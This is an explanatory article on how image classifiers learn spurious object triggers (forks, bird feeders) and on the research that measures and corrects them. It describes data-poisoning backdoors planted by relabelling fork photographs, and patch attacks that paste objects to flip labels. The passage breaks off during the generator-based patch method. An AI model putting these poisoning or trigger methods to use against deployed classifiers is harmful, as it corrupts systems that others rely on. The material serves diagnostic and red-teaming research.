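# Everyday objects as misclassification triggers in image classifiers

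## How a classifier comes to use objects it has no label for

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses a large collection of labelled photographs and gradually adjusts the weights towards values that produce the correct labels. For more than a decade the standard collection has been ImageNet, whose labels include dog breeds, vehicles, dishes and kitchen equipment.

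A photograph's label doesn't specify which part of the image it refers to, so a network learns to use anything that helps predict the label. This can include other objects that often appear in the same photographs, such as a fork beside a plate of pasta. Once a network uses forks in this way, a fork in a drawer can push it towards a food label. A *trigger* is a feature whose presence in an image pushes a network towards a wrong label, called the *target class*. Some triggers arise unintentionally, but people can also plant them. Researchers have labelled fork photographs "cicada" in the training data and produced a network that often outputs "cicada" when an image contains a fork.

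### One label, many objects

The full ImageNet dataset holds about 14 million images, but work on classifiers nearly always uses a smaller part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset in detail. It has 1,000 classes, fixed since 2012, and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 images are for validation, which means checking a network on photographs it did not train on. Each image has exactly one label. The coverage of the classes is uneven. They include 120 breeds of dog, as well as "plate", "dining table", "spatula" and "cleaver", but there is no class for forks.

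ImageNet's creators collected images by typing the name of a class into several search engines, in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say which images contained an object of that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query had fixed the label before any worker saw the image. The workers could only accept or reject that label, did not know what the other classes were, and were told to ignore clutter. So a photograph found by searching for "carbonara" could enter the dataset as "carbonara" with no record of the fork, wine glass and tablecloth also in the picture.

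Several groups have since recorded what else the photographs show. Tsipras and colleagues had workers re-examine 10,000 validation images and found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most workers chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators review the whole validation set and found that 33.3% of images had several valid labels, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in the four earlier efforts they compare. They attribute the higher figure to their original aim of labelling everything visible. They later relaxed that aim because, with objects a few dozen pixels wide, the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case, an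 image labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes.

These counts are of little use for forks because they cover only objects that have their own class. A picture of a pizza with a fork next to it still counts as a picture of one thing. The 33.3% is best read as a minimum for the share of ImageNet photographs that show more than one kind of object, and the true share is probably well above it. Volkov and colleagues also confine their claims to the validation set, while a network learns from the training set. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to give every region of all 1.28 million training images its own class labels. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), a study of which objects appear together, had to use similar machine-made labels because ImageNet supplies none. It set its cut-off for deciding whether an object was present using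 20 hand-labelled images. These machine-made labels also name only ImageNet classes, so they leave out forks too.

An object detector, a network that finds and outlines things in a photograph, can count forks in images that have no fork label if it was trained on a different dataset that labels them. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied two such detectors to ImageNet images and counted a concept as present when it covered at least 100 pixels. One detector recognized 1,230 concepts. The other recognized 182 and was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose categories include forks.

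### From features to scores

A network processes an image in layers. The early layers respond to edges and colours, the later ones to more complex patterns, and the last layer before the output is the *penultimate layer*. It turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_D(x)$, called features. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, $D$ is 2,048. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the network's raw score for class $k$, the *logit*, as

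$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the logit for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

The features in this formula have no names, and an object can affect the answer without having a class of its own. It only has to raise some feature, or combination of features, that the class depends on. A small number of features can decide a class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports that when the final layer of an ImageNet network was refitted so that most weights became zero, about 20 features per class were enough for nearly the same accuracy.

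The training rule shows where the weights come from. After each image the standard procedure changes every final-layer weight by

$$\Delta w_{kj} = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the image has label $k$ and 0 otherwise, $p_k$ is the probability the network gave to class $k$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose feature $j$ is 1 when a fork is in view and 0 when it is not. An image of carbonara with a fork raises the weight from the fork feature to "carbonara" and lowers the weights from the fork feature to the other 999 classes. An image without a fork leaves all of them alone.

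The changes cancel out over the whole training set only when

$$\sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\,y_k(x) = \sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\,p_k(x).$$

For the fork feature, the left side is the number of fork images with label $k$, and the right side is the total probability that the network gives to $k$ on fork images. Training therefore pushes the network's average probability for each label on fork images towards the fraction of fork images with that label. The equality holds only approximately, because real training also penalizes large weights and stops before the two sides match exactly. The same error signal also travels back to earlier layers and strengthens patterns there that would reduce the error, which is how a fork feature can form even though there is no fork label.

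### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,300 images each, and 20 of the classes are dishes of food. A fork appears in 10% of the food images and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Images | Share with a fork | Fork images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 food classes | 26,000 | 10% | 2,600 |
| 980 other classes | 1,274,000 | 0.1% | 1,274 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | | 3,874 |

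Of the 3,874 images with a fork, 2,600 (67%) carry a food label, compared with 2% of all images in the dataset. A fork therefore makes a food label much more likely, even though nine in ten food images have no fork.

A fork is much weaker evidence of which food is in the image. Each food class has 130 fork images, or 3.4% of the total, while non-food classes have 1.3 each on average. If the network could detect only the fork, the balance described above would make each food class 100 times as probable as the average non-food class on a fork image. This is a logit gap of ln 100, or about 4.6.

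A real network detects many things besides forks, which shrinks the gap. When a photograph shows a whole pizza from above, the network already gives "pizza" a probability close to 1, so $(y_k - p_k)$ is close to zero and the fork beside the pizza gains almost no weight. The fork gains weight mainly from images in which the food is small, blurred or half eaten. Even then, it shares that weight with plates and tablecloths. The result also depends on how often forks appear in non-food images. If they appear in 0.5% of those images instead of 0.1%, the share of fork images with a food label drops from 67% to 29%. The argument therefore gives the direction of the link between forks and food labels, but its strength in an actual network has to be measured.

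### What evidence there is

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), who carried out the fork-to-cicada relabelling, remark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that the planted link is "much like" the way any ImageNet network will come to associate forks with food classes. The remark is plausible, and the arithmetic above supports it, but they offer it as an analogy. They do not count the forks in ImageNet or measure what a fork does to the food logits of an ordinary network.

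There is better evidence that networks exploit regularities of this general type. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) looked at desktop computers. More than 75% of the images that show one also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A network that recognised every object perfectly, but did not know which had been the search term, could get the "desktop computer" label right about 30% of the time. Two strong networks got it right 71.1% of the time. They must have used something else in the photographs that correlates with the label. The comparison does not identify it, and it could be the framing of the shot as easily as an object.

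Tsipras and colleagues describe a case in which the likely cue is an object. Photographs labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, often also show a military uniform, which people tend to call the main object. Networks still answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest this is probably because uniforms are common in pickelhaube images but pickelhauben are rare in uniform images, so when both appear, "pickelhaube" is more likely to be the correct label. Both objects have classes in this case.

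The clearest evidence that networks form features for objects without a class comes from outside ImageNet. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway" or "ski resort". Its training labels name no objects. The researchers compared the places where each unit (a single pattern detector in the network) responded most strongly with the output of a separate program that outlines objects. In the last convolutional layer, the deepest layer that still keeps track of position in the image, they found units that matched 51 classes of object. One of these units responded to airplanes, and a threshold on its response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (50% is chance) on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen.

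They then tested whether the network uses such units. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set those four of the 512 units to zero, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Setting the top 20 to zero lowered it to 53.5%, near chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is close to the claim about forks, because the network detects objects it has no labels for and uses them as evidence for a label. However, houses and trees are arguably part of what a ski resort looks like, whereas a fork is not part of carbonara.

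Wong and colleagues give a suggestive example from a network trained on ImageNet. One of the features that their reduced final layer uses for "quill" looks, when visualised, like a glass bottle in the background, presumably the inkwell. This interpretation depends on a person's judgement of generated pictures. They also used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because pictures generated from ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

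A single unit may not be a reliable object detector. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) re-examined 15 units in an ImageNet network that earlier work had identified as bus detectors. Their precision, the share of a detector's hits that are correct, ranged from 0.00 to 0.58. All of them responded more strongly on average to buses than to other things, but they also responded to most images without a bus. A fork feature would probably be similarly graded, spread over several units and partly activated by other thin, shiny objects. It could still add to a logit, because the sum includes partial responses.

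Another way to test whether a classifier relies on an object's surroundings is to remove them. Volkov and colleagues cropped 96,051 labelled objects out of the validation images, and the crops averaged a third the size of the full image. EVA-02, the most accurate network in their comparison, scored 91.4% on whole images and 58.0% on the crops. Lost context may explain part of the drop, but Volkov and colleagues note that networks trained on whole photographs are also poorly prepared for small, tightly cropped objects; the experiment does not separate the two effects.

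The most informative test is to show a network the accompanying object without the class object. Neuhaus and colleagues did this at scale and found that photographs of bird feeders with no bird in them were classified as "hummingbird". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a review of the remaining errors of very accurate ImageNet networks, has a category for similar mistakes, in which the surroundings fit the predicted class but the class itself is absent. The corresponding test for cutlery would count how often a network ranks a food class first for photographs of forks on bare tables or in drawers. No such test appears to have been published. The link between forks and food classes is therefore a well-supported guess, based on a known mechanism and on measurements of similar links.

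### Accidental links and planted ones

*Co-occurrence* means that two objects appear in the same image. Neuhaus and colleagues build their definitions on it. A feature, such as a fork, is *correlated* with a class if it often appears with the class object but also appears without it. A correlated feature is a *spurious feature* if the network uses it as evidence for the class even though it is not part of the class object. A spurious feature is a *harmful spurious feature* if it is enough on its own to produce the class label when the image contains no object of that class.

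A spurious feature is not necessarily harmful. People also use context, and Russakovsky and colleagues note that a person can recognise a quill from a few barely visible feathers near a writer's hand. A network that relies mainly on the pasta to identify "carbonara", but raises the score slightly when there is a fork, may be more accurate as a result. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), an earlier search for spurious features, counted a feature as spurious when most workers judged that it showed a separate object or the background rather than part of the main object. This establishes what the feature depicts, but a further test, like the one just described for bird feeders, is needed to show whether the feature alone can decide the answer.

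A classifier can learn a spurious feature from correctly labelled photos that nobody has tampered with. For example, if photos of carbonara often include a fork, the network can learn to treat the fork as evidence of carbonara. It may then misclassify a photo of a fork without food, even though nobody intended to cause an error.

A person who knows of such a link can also exploit it after training by choosing or composing an image that contains the trigger. This doesn't require changing the network's weights, because the network already learned the link from correctly labeled images.

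To plant a link between a trigger and a target class, someone has to interfere before or during training. The planted link is called a *backdoor*, though Casper and colleagues, like many others, call it a trojan. One way to plant it is *data poisoning*, which means changing some training images or labels so that the trained network misbehaves. In much work on backdoors, researchers edit the images, for instance by adding a small sticker. *Relabelling* changes only the labels of some images that already contain the chosen object. That object is then a *natural-feature trigger*, an ordinary object that was in the scene when someone took the photograph.

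Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the network's accuracy on images without the trigger. A successful backdoor leaves it nearly unchanged, so routine testing does not reveal the backdoor. The *success rate* is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. It depends heavily on which images the testers use and how the trigger got into them.

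Relabelling needs no special training procedure. The label enters the update rule only as $y_k$, so the rule works the same way whether the label is true or false. If enough photographs of forks are labelled "cicada", training increases the weight from forks to "cicada" for the same reason it increased the weight from forks to "carbonara".

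## Bird feeders classified as hummingbirds in untampered networks

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for objects that can trigger a class label on their own, and the bird feeder is their clearest case. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Four different networks classify photographs of feeders without a hummingbird as hummingbirds, although nobody had altered the training images or their labels. Two of those photographs show a bee on the feeder, so the correct label "bee" was available among the ImageNet classes.

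The researchers needed to get candidate objects from the network itself, because a person might guess that feeders matter for hummingbirds but couldn't practically make such guesses for 1,000 classes.

### Splitting a logit into components

The logit for "hummingbird" is a sum of 2,048 terms $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ plus a constant. Single terms are hard to interpret because one object usually affects many of them. But if a feeder appears in only some hummingbird photographs, the terms that respond to feeders will rise and fall together across the photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such joint variation. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to one class at a time and call this class-wise neural PCA.

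They first collect the terms for an image $x$ in a list $\psi_k(x)$, whose $j$-th entry is $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$, and average these lists over the training images of class $k$ to get $\bar\psi_k$. Then they compute the covariance matrix

$$C=\sum_{s\in I_k}\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)^T,$$

where $I_k$ is the set of training images of the class. Its eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the first few are those along which the images differ most. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

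$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=\Big(\sum_{j} v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\;v_l\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which here gives how far the image lies from the class average along $v_l$. The sum in front converts that distance into logit points. A step of length 1 along $v_l$ raises the logit by 1.4 if the only non-zero entries of $v_l$ are 0.8 and 0.6, but by only 0.2 if they are 0.8 and −0.6.

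The directions cover the whole space, so the contributions add up exactly:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{D}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\sum_{j}\bar\psi_{kj}+b_k .$$

The last two terms are the same for every image. If component 2 responds to feeders, $\alpha_2^{(k)}(x)$ is the number of logit points the component adds for this image compared with an average hummingbird photograph. The method depends on variation within the class. An object that appeared in every hummingbird photograph would hardly vary, so its effect would mostly stay in the constant part and might never have its own component.

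### From a component to a named object

To see what a component responds to, the researchers start from a uniformly grey image and change its pixels in 200 steps to increase $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, with a limit on the total change. The starting image contains no objects, so any object that appears comes from the network. For the second hummingbird component, the resulting image shows a bird feeder but no bird.

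This works only on an adversarially robust network, which is trained to resist small malicious changes. Wong and colleagues also used this kind of network. The robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues used is only 57.4% accurate on ImageNet, and it had not yet been shown that more accurate networks behave the same way.

They made such pictures for the 128 components with the largest variance in each class, and kept the ten to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. The procedure increased only one component and did not aim for a high probability, so when the probability is high anyway, that component alone may be able to determine the network's answer.

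A machine-learning researcher then compared each of the ten pictures with the five training photographs in which the component contributed most, using heat maps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class, all five photographs showed it too, and the heat maps mostly highlighted regions outside the class object. The researcher marked 337 components in 13 hours, at about 45 seconds per class. A second person reviewed these and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person could only remove components, the procedure is more likely to miss spurious features than to wrongly include others.

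The earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. It ranked single neurons by their average contribution to a class and had five workers judge each of the top five. Its project website, *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, offers about 6.4 million masks showing where 5,000 features, spurious or not, appear in the photographs. But the search missed the feeder. The top neurons of a class often respond to the same photographs, so the five cover fewer distinct features. For "groom", four of the five were near duplicates, yet the workers judged three of them to be spurious and the other to be part of the groom. Neural PCA on the same network gave separate components for the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. The two totals also count different things, since Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that looked strong enough to decide the answer.

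### Labels that spread and features that two classes share

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways such a feature does harm. In a *spurious class extension*, the network applies a label to images that show the feature but not the class object. For example, it labels feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as a freight car, and eucalyptus leaves as a koala. Ordinary testing does not reveal this, because the test set has few photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and no class for them.

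A *spurious shared feature* appears alongside objects of two classes, but more often with one of them. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but in more of the fireboat photographs. A jet therefore raises the network's score for "fireboat" more than its score for "fountain", and the network labels many fountains as fireboats. Ordinary testing can catch this error because the test set includes fountains.

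In the training set, feeders appear only with hummingbirds, but their red plastic parts imitate flowers, which are also common in photographs of bees. This may be why the networks can classify a photograph of a bee with a feeder as a hummingbird. They similarly label a grasshopper among leaves as a koala.

To test these links on real photographs, the researchers sorted the 9 million images of OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of the spurious component and looked through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image if it did not contain the class object and three ordinary networks gave it the same wrong label. This left between 77 images (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) per class. Many of the 77 showed red flowers because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for more feeders. The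 agreement of the ordinary networks is the main evidence that the training data, rather than a quirk of the robust network, causes the problem.

They also used an image generator to add graffiti or a water jet to existing photographs while changing little else, and the robust network's classification changed to "freight car" or "fireboat". This evidence is weaker because the network's own gradients steered the edits, which may therefore contain more than the visible object.

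### The Spurious ImageNet test

For a quantitative test, the researchers chose 100 of the 322 features, all from different classes, and collected 75 photographs of each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 images.

The score compares the 75 photographs of a class with ImageNet's 50 validation images of the same class. For every possible pair, it asks whether the network gives the real member of the class a higher probability $p_k$ than the image with only the spurious feature:

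$$\mathrm{AUC}_k=\frac{1}{50\cdot 75}\sum_{x}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[p_k(x)>p_k(s)\big].$$

Here $x$ runs over the validation images and $s$ over the spurious ones, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Below 0.5, the images without the object tend to score higher than the images with it. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, and its last column shows the effect of a correction called SpuFix.

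| Network | Training data | Accuracy | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
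| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Mixed large datasets, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | not measured | 0.943 | 0.943 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, including bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus. A network trained on it can assign a feeder to its own class, which probably explains much of the improvement. Some of the benefit disappears when training continues on the usual 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt-L falls from 0.943 to 0.910, and ViT-B from 0.931 to 0.917. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the same decline for the Swin family, but in their own results Swin-B rises from 0.808 to 0.877.

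A network can have a high AUC for a class and still mislabel many images, because AUC measures how images rank against each other, not which label each one receives. Suppose a network gives every real quill a "quill" probability of 0.95 and every page of handwriting 0.80. The AUC is 1, but the network still labels every page "quill". In practice, the ConvNeXt-L network with ImageNet-21k pre-training has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it assigns that label to 71% of the handwriting images by one count in the paper and 76% by another. For "puck", the AUC is 0.69 and the corresponding share is 100%. The puck is very small or not visible in the training photographs, so the network has learned players and rink boards instead. *Hard ImageNet*, a dataset built around 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, is consistent with this explanation, since its objects are smaller and further from the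 centre than those in a comparison set, and networks rely more on the surroundings.

### What the choice of images does to the scores

Spurious ImageNet includes only images that at least two of four networks (the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) had already mislabelled. Because of this selection, scores on the dataset don't estimate how often a network would label a garden feeder a hummingbird.

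The choice of images also biases comparisons between networks, because it disadvantages the networks used to select them and their close relatives. ConvNeXt-B scores 0.802, well below the 0.851 of ResNet-50, which is less accurate but was not used for selection. This gap is consistent with a selection effect but doesn't prove one, since ResNet-101 was not used either and scores only 0.748. The gain from ImageNet-21k is best measured on ViT-B, whose family was not used for selection. Its score rises from 0.850 to 0.917, a clear gain, though smaller than ConvNeXt-L's rise from 0.803 to 0.910.

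In a small additional test that avoids the problem, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, without consulting any network. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Thirty images and one weak network are limited evidence, but the errors are clearly not just a product of the filtering.

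### Subtracting the feeder

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, its contribution can be removed from the logit. SpuFix does this without retraining:

$$\text{corrected logit}=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\ \text{spurious}}\big[\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big]_+ .$$

The sum runs over the components marked as spurious for class $k$. Because $[a]_+$ equals $a$ when $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the formula subtracts only positive contributions. A feeder can no longer raise the hummingbird score above what the rest of the picture supports, and the formula does not lower the score of a picture without a feeder.

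To apply the correction to a different network, the researchers identify the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the robust network's feeder component across the hummingbird training images. They then subtract the positive contribution along that direction.

On the robust ResNet-50, the mean AUC rises from 0.630 to 0.763, and AUC improves in 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", whose spurious feature is a shop front, it rises from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues welcome part of this loss because, for classes such as "puck", the object is often missing from the cropped test image and the network had relied on spurious features to classify it correctly.

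Strong networks gain much less, typically between 0.003 and 0.025. The transfer works well between similar networks. For example, the robust ResNet-50 from *Salient ImageNet* goes from 0.651 to 0.764, nearly as large a gain as the original network's. More distant networks may represent the feeder along several directions, which a single matched direction doesn't capture, and they also have less to gain.

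SpuFix uses the same components that were used to select the test images, so those images favour it. On the thirty unfiltered photographs, a fairer check, the wrong labels fell from six to three for hummingbird, from eight to four for gondola and from seven to none for flagpole. The network has no class for feeders or flags, so any label it gives them is wrong. After the correction, three feeders previously labelled "hummingbird" became "red wine", "lipstick" and "vase", and several flags became "parachute".

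### Vision-language models that report absent objects

These results date from 2022 and 2023 and concern networks with a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, which turns an image into features, with a language model, and it answers questions about the image in words. Such a model could answer that it sees a feeder, so the lack of a label would not explain its mistaking one for a hummingbird.

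In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, three members of the same group, asked three of these models whether they could see a given object in photographs that did not contain it. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the models. Its instructions gave a garden bird feeder as an example for "hummingbird". The researchers retrieved matching photographs from a very large web collection, discarded any in which an object detector found even slight signs of the object, and kept those for which the model answered "yes". They then retrieved photographs similar to each of these to see whether the error repeated. A second version of the search started from images they had optimised to mislead the model.

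The searches found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. In a hand-checked sample from one of the models, 5.2% of the images did contain the reported object and 7.8% were unclear. Co-occurrence explains some of the false reports but probably not all of them. PaliGemma, a Google model, reports a fireboat in images of police using a water cannon and a cello in images of sheet music. Other errors, such as baobab trees reported as sausages or rubber boots as apples, have no obvious link to objects that appear together.

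A search that keeps only failures cannot measure how much the accompanying object matters. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing images with and without it. GPT-4 proposed up to 32 accompanying objects for each target object, and a detector ranked photographs without the target by how clearly they showed each accompanying object. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about the top 50 and bottom 50. The table shows how often they reported the absent target, averaged over the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet.

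| Model | Accompaniment present | Accompaniment absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 1.9% |

For LLaVA and the object "bird", the most influential accompaniment was again a feeder. The figures somewhat overstate the typical effect because they use the accompaniment with the largest gap for each class. Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and found that chance does not explain them, but they warn against using the numbers to rank models. In the text, they report that the increase on ImageNet is 18 times or more, but for Qwen3.5 it is about 10. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, is the newest in either study. It is not yet known how far the largest models of 2026 share the problem.

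Both the vision encoder and the language model seem to contribute to such errors in vision-language models. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) attributes them to objects and events that occur together in the pre-training data. Hosseini and colleagues took the vision encoder's features alone and fitted a simple weighted sum to recognise each class, much like the final layer of a classifier. Its accuracy depended on what accompanied the object about as strongly as that of the complete Qwen2-VL model. Augustin and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model, using images that had misled PaliGemma. The share of false reports ranged from 26% to 49% in the simpler version of the search. The model with the fewest false reports was also the least likely to recognise objects that were present.

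Hosseini and colleagues tried several instructions, with mixed results, counting false reports on photographs from Spurious ImageNet and correct recognitions on photographs from Hard ImageNet. Telling the model to beware of misleading backgrounds increased false reports, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking for a description of the image first cut LLaVA's false reports to 5.6%, but its recognition rate for real objects in unusual surroundings also fell, from 85.2% to 72.0%. Further training had a clearer benefit. After Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images that had misled it, its accuracy on a separate set of difficult images rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, though its captions and answers to other questions became slightly worse.

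### Food classes and tableware

Two of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, "cheeseburger" and "bakery", are related to food, and Neuhaus and colleagues discuss no tableware features in their text. This is weak evidence about forks, because the method is badly suited to finding them. It examines one class at a time and keeps ten components per class, each of which should be able to make the network predict that class. A fork is evidence for many dishes, so it could raise all their scores by a similar amount without making any one of them the highest. The human labellers would then never see it.

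The nearest case in these studies involves a vision-language model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT. Augustin and colleagues found 66 images of wooden kitchen utensils in which the model wrongly detected Baumkuchen, a German layered cake. It made the same error in 111 images of fountain pens, which suggests that the error is not simply due to an association between utensils and dessert.

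## Cats pasted onto photocopiers and other object combinations

The tests with bird feeders leave the class object out of the picture, while another kind of test keeps it in and adds something else. A researcher pastes a patch from one photograph into another and checks whether the network's label changes. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used this method in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* and found that pictures of cats can make an ImageNet network classify photocopiers as printers. The correct label, "photocopier", is called the *source class*, and the incorrect label, "printer", is called the *target class*.

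The two versions of the photograph differ only in the patch, so the patch must cause the change. Photographs collected from the web, like those of the feeders, can differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. However, pasted scenes look artificial, and a patch hides whatever was behind it.

### Finding combinations by hand

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped the features of InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. They recorded how a layer's units responded to one spot in each of a million training images, grouped similar responses, and generated a picture of what triggers each group. They also estimated how much each group raises the logit of each class. Comparing these estimates for two classes shows which features favour one over the other.

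One feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball". The same detector apparently responds to both red stitching and white teeth in a pink mouth. A detector for steam locomotives also seems to help the network recognise a diver's air tank, and adding a patch resembling a locomotive changed the label from "snorkel" to "scuba diver".

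Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan pushed the label towards "wok". Carter and colleagues suspect this is because the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

For each of the three pairs, the researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs. The classifier's label changed to the target class for about two in five photographs, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come merely from covering the original object.

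Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described single units with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored a formula $C$ by how well the pixels it covers match the pixels $M_n$ where unit $n$ responds strongly:

$$\text{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{|M_n\cap C|}{|M_n\cup C|}.$$

If two regions each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The actual scores averaged only 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, so even the better descriptions fit loosely.

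The descriptions of what individual units respond to were still accurate enough to predict some errors. In a network that classifies scenes, a unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a corridor, the label changed to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same photographs did not make this error, so they attribute it to a quirk of this one. But when they recoloured the water of a swimming hole blue, many of the networks switched to "grotto", which they attribute to bias in the shared training data. A very small patch left the original label in place.

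Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their program looks for a description that people would be likely to give the regions where a unit responds, but unlikely to give regions in general. They used the descriptions to find and delete units that respond to written text, which made a classifier more accurate on images with misleading text. The three pasted-object attacks in this work used one photograph each, as Casper and colleagues point out, so they do not show how often such a patch would succeed.

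### Patches from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an optimisation procedure to suggest which objects to paste. They started with BigGAN, a program that generates pictures, and looked for a change $\delta$ to its internal values that would turn its output into an effective patch:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\Big].$$

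Here $A$ pastes the generated patch into photograph $x$ at position $l$ after a random distortion $t$, and $C$ is the classifier. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the target class $y$ a low probability, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises fine-grained noise. Because the procedure averages over many photographs and positions, the patch cannot depend on the details of one picture. The generator also makes recognisable shapes more likely than the noise-like patterns that usually result from optimising pixels directly.

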